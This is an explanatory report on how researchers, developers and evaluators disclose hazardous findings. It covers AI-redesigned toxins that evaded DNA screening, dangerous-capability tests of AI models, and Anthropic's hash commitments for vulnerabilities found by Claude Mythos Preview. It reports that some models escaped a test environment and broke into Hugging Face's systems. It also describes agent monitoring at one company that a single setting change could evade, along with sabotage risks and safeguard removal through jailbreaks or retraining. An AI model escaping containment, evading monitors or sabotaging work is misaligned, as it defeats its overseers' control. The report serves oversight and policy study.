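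Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said the group asked of each item what someone could do with it, and whether publishing it would add to what was already available. That comparison allowed the authors to restore much of what the preprint had omitted. They sorted the remainder into three tiers:

- The redesigned protein sequences, which might save someone with bad intentions the trouble of generating their own.
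- The same sequences with a record of which ones the screening tools flagged, which would help such a person considerably more.
- The code that produced the designs, which other researchers need if they want to reproduce the study or build stronger screening.

Any researcher may apply by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert biosecurity committee reviews the request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. IBBIS modelled the process on how DNA suppliers check their customers. Alexanian expects that most applicants with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking will be approved, and people without an institution can explain why they have none. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think the decision is wrong.

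Microsoft has described how the restrictions can end, but not how a researcher's access would end. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS can no longer do the job. Microsoft has paid for an endowment so that the programme can continue indefinitely. Cutting off an approved user would achieve little because they would already have the files, so the protection depends on choosing recipients carefully and on the agreement they sign.

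### What the detection rates give away

Patched screening software misses about 3 per cent of designs, but an attacker who reads that figure learns less than the foreign ministry that found out which of its ciphers was failing. The figure is an average. It doesn't identify the designs that got through, because that record is in a restricted tier, or the weakest supplier. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four tools again and labelled them only by number.

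Failed attempts also have more serious consequences here than with a chatbot. If every design had an independent 3 per cent chance of passing, a buyer would trigger about 32 flags on average before one got through, and each flag would give the supplier a reason to investigate the customer. The design that passed might still not work.

The figures from before the fix are more useful to an attacker, because they apply to any supplier still running the old software. Microsoft says suppliers have adopted the patches globally. If some have not, attackers can learn from the paper that those suppliers are vulnerable, which leaves the suppliers in much the same position as the owners of unpatched computers before WannaCry.

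To repair its software, a supplier needed the designs, a record of which ones its own tool had missed, and the scores that showed which misses mattered. A percentage alone would not have been enough. The supplier also needed harmless sequences for comparison, because a program that flagged every order would be useless even though it missed nothing. The companies in the group got all of this privately, long before the paper appeared.

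The published rates were therefore mainly for others, such as suppliers deciding whether to update and governments deciding whether to pay for better screening. Alexanian said that earlier warnings about AI and biology often included little data because their authors feared misuse, and that researchers who had read them found this study much more convincing. Jay Gazlay of CISA wants the same kind of proof for software flaws. Hiding the tools' names also hurts defenders, because a supplier choosing between the tools cannot tell from the published results which is best.

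### Misses, unscreened orders and gatekeeping

Three per cent may be too many, because a single working toxin could kill. Diggans replies that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins, and that the software is one defence among several. Wittmann and Wheeler's paper also cites a laboratory study that made redesigned versions of harmless proteins. It found that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to get past patched software and still keep it working.

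The same paper, published in July 2026, reports a harder version of the original test, in which the software had less of each sequence to examine. Two of the four patched tools did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that patched tools are effective against widely used AI design tools.

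They do not expect this to last, because the patched software still depends on some resemblance to known proteins and design tools are improving. The lasting remedy would be software that predicts what a protein does, which *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) also advocates, but no such software is ready for use on real orders. Diggans would like someone to repeat the whole exercise every six months. The design tools in the original study were already two years old when the paper came out, so a detection rate of this kind goes out of date quickly.

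Better screening software has no effect on suppliers that don't screen. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) reported that no country legally required screening. A US framework issued that year would direct federal research money to suppliers that screen, but the government was rewriting it by the time the *Science* paper appeared. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that not every supplier needs to screen, because an attacker would run a serious risk with every order if roughly 80 per cent of commercial suppliers screened and nobody outside could tell which ones.

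On this argument, a list of the suppliers that do not screen would be a hazardous finding. The secrecy looks fragile, however, because suppliers such as Twist talk openly about their screening, and a buyer could infer that those who say nothing may not screen. A legal requirement to screen would not depend on this secrecy, at least within one country. IFP is also a main organiser of a letter asking the US Congress to make screening compulsory. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* reproduces part of it.

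Gatekeeping is the hardest of these objections to answer. Other scientists must ask a committee's permission before they can fully check a published result, while the people most able to misuse the material may not need access to it. Beal reasoned that anyone with the skill to repeat the experiment in a few hours was "already in the room", so there was no point in trying to keep them out. The restrictions therefore mainly hinder people who could use finished designs but could not produce them, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" describes. Whether that justifies the burden on honest researchers depends partly on how many of them IBBIS turns away or deters from applying.

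The burden would grow if the practice spread to data that many people need urgently. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, suggests that a separate proposal to restrict some pathogen data might have limited access to much of the early research on how mutations changed the coronavirus. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching restrictions to the level of risk, which would leave most material open. That is a good answer for the Paraphrase data on thousands of redesigned toxins, which few people would need in an emergency, but it is less convincing for pandemic research, where the most dangerous data may also be the most urgently needed.

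Horvitz hopes that other fields will copy the arrangement, and the team has already used it again for the supplementary data of its 2026 paper. The slow, improvised process that led to the arrangement is also changing. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of the sequences that screening should catch, has drawn up data-sharing agreements based on standard practice in computer security. Alexanian and colleagues report that the consortium is now setting up a permanent working group so that people who find such weaknesses will know whom to tell.

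## What developers publish about dangerous-capability tests

The DNA suppliers in the Paraphrase Project could fix their software, so publication could wait until they had. A company that finds dangerous capabilities in its AI model often has nothing to patch. It also has a commercial interest in how the result sounds, and outsiders may not know that it ran a test.

A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities can disclose only that the test took place. It can also publish whether the model crossed a threshold, how often the model succeeded, how the test worked, and the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. More detail lets outsiders check more of the developer's account, but it also gives attackers and rivals more to use.

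### From a yes or no to a transcript

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. If the assurance is honest, OpenAI had no internal results that contradicted METR's, but outsiders don't learn what the company measured or how thoroughly it tested.

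Some disclosures state only whether a model crossed a set performance threshold. Anthropic did this for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, without giving precise scores. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, recommend this as the minimum for the public. Readers learn whether the model crossed the threshold but not how close it came, and the company usually sets the threshold itself. Companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks, and every company got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe", which a company can interpret after it has seen the result.

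The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published much more in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

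A threshold report could truthfully have stated that only one model had finished the simulation, but readers would not have learned that an older model, which Anthropic had already released to the public, got halfway. The average number of steps is also useful because ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 60 per cent.

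A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. The case is stronger because the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, no other model had ever solved it.

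AISI also reported that each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and that results were still improving at that limit. At a rate of 3 successes in 10 attempts, a success would take at most about 333 million tokens on average. A chart shows how many steps each model completed for a given number of tokens. An attacker with access to a model could use the chart to plan how many tokens to use, and a rival developer could use it to set a target.

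Some details of the method made the result less worrying. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. Without these details, a reader could mistake 3 in 10 for the chance of taking over a real company. AISI also explained that the first version had failed at Cooling Tower while working through ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment. These caveats help governments and customers judge the danger and are of almost no use to attackers.

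Transcripts are more useful for checking a result but more dangerous to release. They can show whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the testers did a poor job of drawing it out. They can also contain hazardous information, such as details of a pathogen or a weakness in the safeguards. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had cut from one of its public reports after OpenAI reviewed it, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, but readers cannot check this without the missing extracts.

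### The same model with and without safeguards

Readers can misinterpret a success rate if they do not know which version of the model the testers used. A *pre-mitigation* test uses a version that does not refuse requests, and a *post-mitigation* test uses the version with safeguards. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report both results because readers need each one to interpret the other.

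A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have dangerous knowledge, which someone could reach with a jailbreak, by stealing the weights, or by training the model further until it stops refusing. The developer might reasonably offer it as a hosted service but should not let people download it. A model that agrees to everything may do little harm if it knows nothing dangerous, but its developer should still worry that the same weak safeguards may fail to protect a more capable successor. If a model has both dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards, Bowen and colleagues would not deploy it in any form until the safeguards improve.

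The researchers illustrated the point with four models prominent in 2024. Companies keep pre-mitigation versions private, so the researchers estimated their capability indirectly with WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could help someone cause harm. The questions are mild enough that models almost never refuse them, so a model's score gives a lower limit on what it would know without safeguards.

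To measure the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, closer to what someone developing a chemical weapon might ask. They kept the 39 requests that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model complied.

| Model | Correct on the chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
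| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

Bowen and colleagues chose two limits on the score for illustration. If scores above 60 per cent are unacceptable, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any deployment. OpenAI might safely offer o1 as a hosted service if it protected the weights and prevented harmful retraining, and the other two models might be safe even to download. If scores up to 80 per cent are acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release, but GPT-4o's readiness to comply would still be a warning about its successors. o1 would look similar to GPT-4o in a report with only the chemistry scores, and similar to the two less knowledgeable models in a report with only the compliance rates.

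Multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy gives a rough idea of what an ordinary user could get. If o1 complies 12 per cent of the time and both OpenAI models answer 72 per cent of the questions correctly, o1 would give a correct answer to about 9 per cent of dangerous requests and GPT-4o to 36 per cent. Someone who got past the safeguards entirely would get correct answers to 72 per cent of requests from either model. This assumes that compliance and accuracy are independent, and a multiple-choice score probably overstates what a model can explain without seeing the options.

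The experiment is small enough that one of its 39 requests moves a compliance rate by 2.6 percentage points, and answering chemistry questions is far from making a weapon. Bowen and colleagues do not treat the numbers as definitive, but they checked their indirect method on Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone can download. Further training made those models refuse much less often without lowering their chemistry scores, so the scores are a reasonable stand-in for a proper pre-mitigation test.

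A survey of published safety reports found that companies rarely gave test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards, although customers could retrain some versions without restrictions on the data. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not say how often it still refused. Meta reported in one sentence that it had found no meaningful *uplift* from Llama 3.1, and readers could not tell which version it had tested. Uplift is what a tool adds to a person's existing ability to cause harm. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation.

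Publishing both a model's pre-mitigation score and its compliance rate can help attackers. A high pre-mitigation score makes the model's weights more attractive to thieves, and a high compliance rate helps attackers choose which model to ask. Bowen and colleagues would therefore let a company publish only threshold results when the details are dangerous. Government institutes would receive the rest in confidence and write a public summary. Citizens would have to trust the institute to make the comparison for them, since two threshold statements do not contain enough information to make it.

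### What outside evaluators see

An outside evaluator can check a company's claims more closely than the public can, if the company shares enough information. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure to evaluators. They apply these levels to training data, the set-up in which the model will run and, most important here, the company's own test results and its safeguards.

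| Level | The company's own test results | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Statements about the tests, such as yes or no answers | A list of safeguards, known vulnerabilities and types of incident |
| Substantial | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | How filters work, how accurate they are and when they intervene |
| Comprehensive | Full reports, red-teaming transcripts and analyses of how well safeguards work | Direct access to safety classifiers, and the data used to train refusals, including attack prompts |

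Comprehensive disclosure lets an evaluator find out whether a reassuring result came from a weak test. But if the disclosed material leaked, it could also give attackers prompts that defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping such material on monitored systems, where access expires and the company can see who opened what. They argue that other industries already manage comparable risks this way.

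Short deadlines limit what evaluators can find, even with good access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With so little time, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A published statement that outside evaluators found nothing dangerous therefore means little unless the developer also states how much time and access they had.

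### Who can block a finding

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

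Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out four things that evaluators could make public afterwards:

- Nothing, not even that the assessment took place.
- A statement that it took place, with the company, purpose and dates.
- A summary of the findings, the access the evaluators had and their recommendations.
- A detailed report that also gives the methods, evidence and unresolved questions.

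The agreement could also contain an exit clause letting the developer block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a reluctant developer to take part, but it would also let the developer publish good results and suppress bad ones. Readers who knew about the clause might guess that silence meant bad news, but they could not be sure, since a developer might also block a report to protect an unpatched system.

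METR and Redwood published a detailed report on the Hugging Face investigation, which explained the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and conditions. METR had more freedom in its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied confidential information without asking to approve the text. METR still removed some supporting context from that report without marking each omission.

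In the paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluators would control the text and tell readers whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar limits, which would let a company redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material. "Commercially sensitive" needs a tight definition, because a company could lose customers over almost any serious safety failure.

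Evaluators can often publish more once the developer has fixed a weakness, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. METR found that some of Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it avoided that monitoring. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. Because METR published these details and not just a verdict, other developers can look for the same mistakes in their own systems.

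Evaluators' rights mostly depend on what companies agree to, but some laws now require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. It also calls for reports on catastrophic risks from companies' internal use of AI, quarterly by default. Under the EU's code, signatories give their frameworks to the EU AI Office, a regulator, and use qualified independent evaluators. The code's second draft would have required them to compare a model's risks with and without safeguards. Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit.

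A rule that holds a company to its own framework is weak if the company promises little in it. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18 per cent, partly because many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. They also note that it is unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. A company that has made no precise promise about publishing test results may face little risk of being fined.

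### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 covers sabotage the model might commit on its own initiative, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting safety research, and concludes that the risk of catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. It gave some external reviewers the full version and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

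METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was sound, and whether the redaction fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's. It also asked whether any redaction affected METR's own disagreements with the report. It had used the same criteria a few months earlier for a pilot report, when it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025).

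Anthropic said that four of its five redactions protected intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, but METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. METR also thought that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, though the company could have released some information from one passage with little downside.

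This was a real check because METR had read the missing text and could disagree publicly. METR (2026) also said it would update its review if Anthropic changed the public report in a way that affected METR's opinions. However, METR judged only the passages Anthropic had visibly removed. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the report.

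Anthropic told METR that its scan of the model's training environments for incentives to seek power had failed for 4 per cent of them. It also said that a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than the published score. METR disclosed both facts in its review. Anthropic's report had left them out without marking a redaction, so someone who read only that report would not have known to ask about them.

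METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found parts of the public evidence thin. For example, the main evidence for a limit on what the model could do on its own was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. Restoring the redacted passages would not have fixed that, because the redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

### Do published results fuel a race?

The US Department of Defense has its officials consider whether news of a performance level would spur a rival. Some people who worry about AI taking over made a similar argument against publishing what language models can do. Paul Christiano disagreed in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He had helped start ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR, and wanted it to publish more. The group had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts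 or details of the agents, the programs that let a language model carry out multi-step tasks.

Christiano accepted that good test results could attract investment and that better knowledge of a model's limits could speed up research, but he thought ignorance was worse. A developer that underestimates its model may spend too little on security, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities. Christiano believed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent, and his "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the downsides.

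Christiano gave several reasons for expecting publication to do little harm. One was that the people pushing AI forward were already spending so much that extra enthusiasm would add little. They also needed test reports less than outsiders did, because they worked with the models every day. A published result would therefore do more to inform governments and the public than to speed up the leading laboratories.

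Another of Christiano's reasons was that faster progress now would partly slow progress later, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He also thought that time would be worth more later, when more powerful systems would prompt more work on safety and policy. Suppose publication speeds up AI by one day now and slows it by *c* days later, and a later day is worth *v* times as much for safety work. The net gain is *cv* − 1 days. For improvements in agents, Christiano guessed that *c* was about 0.5 and *v* about 2, so the gain and loss roughly cancel out. He considered values of *c* from 0 to 0.9 reasonable.

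This part of the argument is weaker now than when Christiano made it. His value for *c* assumed that agents attracted far less money than the models themselves and that many easy improvements remained. He noted that *c* averages zero across all kinds of progress and is probably negative where investment is already high. Developers now use agents to automate parts of their own research, so agents are hardly neglected. If *c* has fallen to zero, a day of acceleration means losing a full day. But higher spending strengthens his point that a little more enthusiasm makes less difference.

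GPT-2's history fits his view fairly well. OpenAI's published scores encouraged students to copy the model, but the students did not overtake OpenAI, and NVIDIA would probably have built larger models anyway. The AISI results are harder to interpret. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better within a month, but that was probably too soon for anyone to have trained a model in response to the April figures.

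AISI's current practice of naming models may encourage competition more than its earlier practice did. Bowen and colleagues note that in 2024 it tested four models and published the findings without naming the models. In 2026 it named Mythos Preview and its competitors and compared their scores on a chart. A company can advertise a good place on that chart, and its rivals can aim to beat it. Removing the names would weaken both incentives, but customers could not tell which product a warning concerned.

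Christiano was mainly concerned with AI takeover, so his estimate leaves out criminals who use a success rate to choose a tool. He also discussed investors and researchers more than rival governments, whose reactions worry the Department of Defense. Nobody has measured how much a published test leads any of these readers to speed up or change their plans. His argument is strongest for success rates on models that competitors can already test. It is weaker for transcripts and agent designs, which he also wanted published, because readers can use them to reproduce the result.

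### Justifying a restriction and reviewing it later

Even if most results should be public, someone has to decide which to withhold and for how long. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure that begins with four levels of disclosure. At the most open level, researchers publish their code, data and results. At the other three, they publish a redacted version, share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, or announce that the material exists and release it later. IBBIS's handling of the toxin data resembles the vetted option, and the staged release of GPT-2 resembles the delayed one.

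Navaie proposes that a committee decide on each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. When the knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it would still have to name an external reviewer if the researchers claimed that their work reduces the risk of catastrophe. For claims that justify deploying a model, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve research on human subjects.

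The committee would have to put five things in writing:

- Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
- How plausible the misuse is and how much harm it could do.
- Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger.
- Which level of disclosure applies.
- When, or under what condition, someone will reconsider the restriction.

If any of these is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. For each approved restriction, a public log would record the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the signatories' names. Anyone could challenge a restriction as too broad, question the committee's independence or object that the review date had passed. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would have had no part in the first decision.

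Suppose a laboratory wants to withhold the transcripts of a model completing a 32-step network attack. Its committee might conclude that criminals could reuse the commands against small companies, and that removing the commands would make the transcripts useless for checking the result. The laboratory could share the transcripts with vetted evaluators and plan to review the decision three months later. The case for secrecy would be weaker if, by then, defenders had fixed the weaknesses or a freely available model could carry out the attack without the transcripts.

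The log also reveals information, because readers of an entry stating that a laboratory has withheld attack prompts learn that the prompts exist and probably work. The NSA would object to that, though a log can describe the material in broad terms. A larger problem is that the procedure is voluntary, and a committee for every restriction would take up a lot of experts' time. Navaie tested a scoring system for research practices on eight published papers, but did not test whether the committees would make good decisions.

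METR's review of the Opus 4.6 redactions covered much of what Navaie asks for, including an independent reader and a public judgement on each stated reason. METR's four criteria did not include a date for reconsidering the redactions. Navaie's procedure would have required a date for each of the five passages, after which anyone could have demanded a new review.

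## Claude Mythos Preview and its unpatched vulnerabilities, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Over 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld most of the details, and outsiders could check very little of what it said. METR had been able to judge the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report because it had read the missing text. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of fifteen secret documents and promised to release them later.

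*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how the search worked. The team placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. Claude ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and separate copies of the model each took a file, starting with the most promising. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and either reported no bug or wrote a report with steps for reproducing one. A final copy filtered out the trivial reports. Anyone with a capable enough model could follow this method. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic published how well the model performed and most of the method but withheld the model.

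Anthropic shared the model with the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them, and by late May there were about 50. At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic said the partners had asked for this. The rule was awkward because one partner's discovery might help another company protect its software. In May Anthropic changed the terms, and Quartz (2026) reports that partners may now share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, provided they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

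The restriction on the model itself failed at least once. Tymoteusz, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, relayed a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of its launch. Anthropic could still shut them out because the model was hosted, an option Stability AI did not have after someone leaked the weights of Stable Diffusion.

### What the April figures gave away

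Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could write attacks on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) explains that each model had five attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of its 250 trials, or 72.4 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in two. Every trial started from a crash that someone had already found, and the test version of Firefox lacked the sandbox, a barrier between a hijacked web page and the rest of the computer. Nobody had replicated Anthropic's test.

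A browser maker could conclude from the result that it now needed to quickly fix crashes it might once have left for a later release. An attacker learned that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, was poor at writing exploits, but could not legitimately get Mythos Preview, which was better at it. A rival developer learned how far ahead Anthropic was on a test that the rival could largely rebuild, because old versions of Firefox are public.

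Carlini and colleagues also wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model for this work, and that the skill had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This would probably encourage a rival more than the success rate would, because it implies that the rival's own next model may gain the skill without a special programme.

The evidence of how much effort was needed came mainly from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, found a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. At roughly $20 a run and one success in a thousand, the formula *c/p* (cost per run divided by the chance of success) gives $20,000 for that flaw,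 which is a better guide to what a similar search would cost.

Defenders can use the figure to budget for a search of their own software. It is a small sum for a bank, though perhaps not for volunteers who maintain a free program. Criminals could also afford it, so their obstacle is getting a good enough model. A government that already has such a model, or expects to train one, learns from the figure that it could cheaply collect a large number of flaws in other people's software.

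The team also reported what Mythos Preview failed to do. In several thousand scans of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. It did write attacks that let an ordinary user take complete control of a Linux machine. Defenders can learn from these results which protections still work, but attackers can also learn to look first for a way into an ordinary account.

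Defenders could infer that many urgent updates were coming from the statement that over 99 per cent of the flaws were unpatched, but they had nothing to install. Attackers presumably assumed already that Linux and the major browsers contained unknown flaws. They learned that a model could find such flaws in quantity, and that searching the same software with another model might turn up some that still worked. Some of Anthropic's remarks were specific enough to narrow the search for someone who knows the code well. It said that it was reporting another exploit to FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD, and that one Linux flaw arose because the kernel deliberately reveals a memory address to ordinary programs.

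### Fingerprints of secret documents

Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they published *hash commitments*. A hash function converts a document of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

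Suppose a researcher writes "The login page of Program X accepts an empty password" and publishes only the sentence's hash on 7 April. In August, after the maker has fixed the program, she publishes the sentence itself. Anyone can then hash it, check that the result matches the hash from April, and conclude that she had this exact sentence by 7 April.

The match does not show that Program X ever accepted an empty password, that the flaw was serious, or that she found it herself. She could also have committed to a hundred guesses and released only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic reduced this last problem by promising to release all fifteen documents and stating what each was about, such as an attack on a web browser or a way past a smartphone's lock screen.

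The method depends on two properties of the hash function. Outsiders must not be able to recover the document from its hash (pre-image resistance), and the researcher must not be able to prepare two documents with the same hash and choose between them later (collision resistance). Carlini and colleagues mention only pre-image resistance, but SHA-3, the standard function they used, is designed to provide both.

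In a footnote, they warn that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the files could even be empty. Anyone can rule out completely empty files by computing the hash of one and seeing that it is not among the fifteen hashes, but this check would not detect a page of nonsense.

The same check works on any text an outsider can guess. If attackers know the researcher always writes "The flaw is in file" followed by a name, and the program has 2,000 files, they can hash all 2,000 sentences in a moment and see which one matches. To prevent this, she can add a long random string to the sentence before hashing it, and publish both at the end. With 32 random hexadecimal digits, each sentence has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions, far too many to try.

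### The deadline and the ledger

Anthropic promised to replace each hash it published in April with a link to the matching document no later than "90 plus 45 days" after reporting the flaw to the affected party. The 90 days are the usual time allowed for a fix, and the other 45 give users time to install it. If Anthropic reported a flaw on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

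On 17 July, the post by Carlini and colleagues still listed all fifteen hashes without the documents behind them. Anthropic was still within its promised 135-day limit for any flaw reported since early March, but it had not given the dates of its reports. One document was late by a stricter standard, Anthropic's policy of generally waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. It concerned a flaw in a cryptography library that had become public on 7 April, 101 days earlier. It is not established whether Anthropic published all fifteen documents within the 135-day limit.

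In May Anthropic introduced a public ledger of hashes for its findings in open-source software, which anyone may read and which volunteers often maintain. Each entry becomes more informative in three stages:

- Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the entry contains only the hash and the date of the commitment.
- Once Anthropic has sent its report, the entry also gives the finding's status, its date of discovery and ratings of its severity.
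- When the disclosure window closes, the entry names the project and the kind of bug, and links to a page with the text behind the hash.

Outsiders can count the secret findings and see how serious Anthropic thinks the reported ones are, without learning which programs to attack. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, so it cannot quietly drop its wrong guesses. The commitment dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. Proving a date requires a saved copy of the ledger.

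The text behind each ledger hash includes the project, the location of the flaw, the steps for reproducing it and several exact times. Anthropic does not list any random padding. A full report is probably too long and detailed for anyone to guess, but padding would be easy to add and would protect entries that contain little text. Opening a ledger entry does not open an April commitment, even for the same flaw, because the two use different document formats and hash lengths.

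Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined the ledger about three weeks after its launch. He reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without Anthropic revealing them, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. The ledger had not changed since its launch and lacked the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747, the only one from April that he could identify by its CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw.

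By 2 November Anthropic had added that flaw and many others to the ledger. The number of findings marked as fixed had risen from 27 to 217, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Garrity had doubted that Anthropic would keep the ledger going, but it evidently had. These totals do not show whether it revealed the ten overdue findings promptly.

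### From candidates to patches

Anthropic also publishes a dashboard that counts its open-source findings at each step between discovery and repair. The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| Findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
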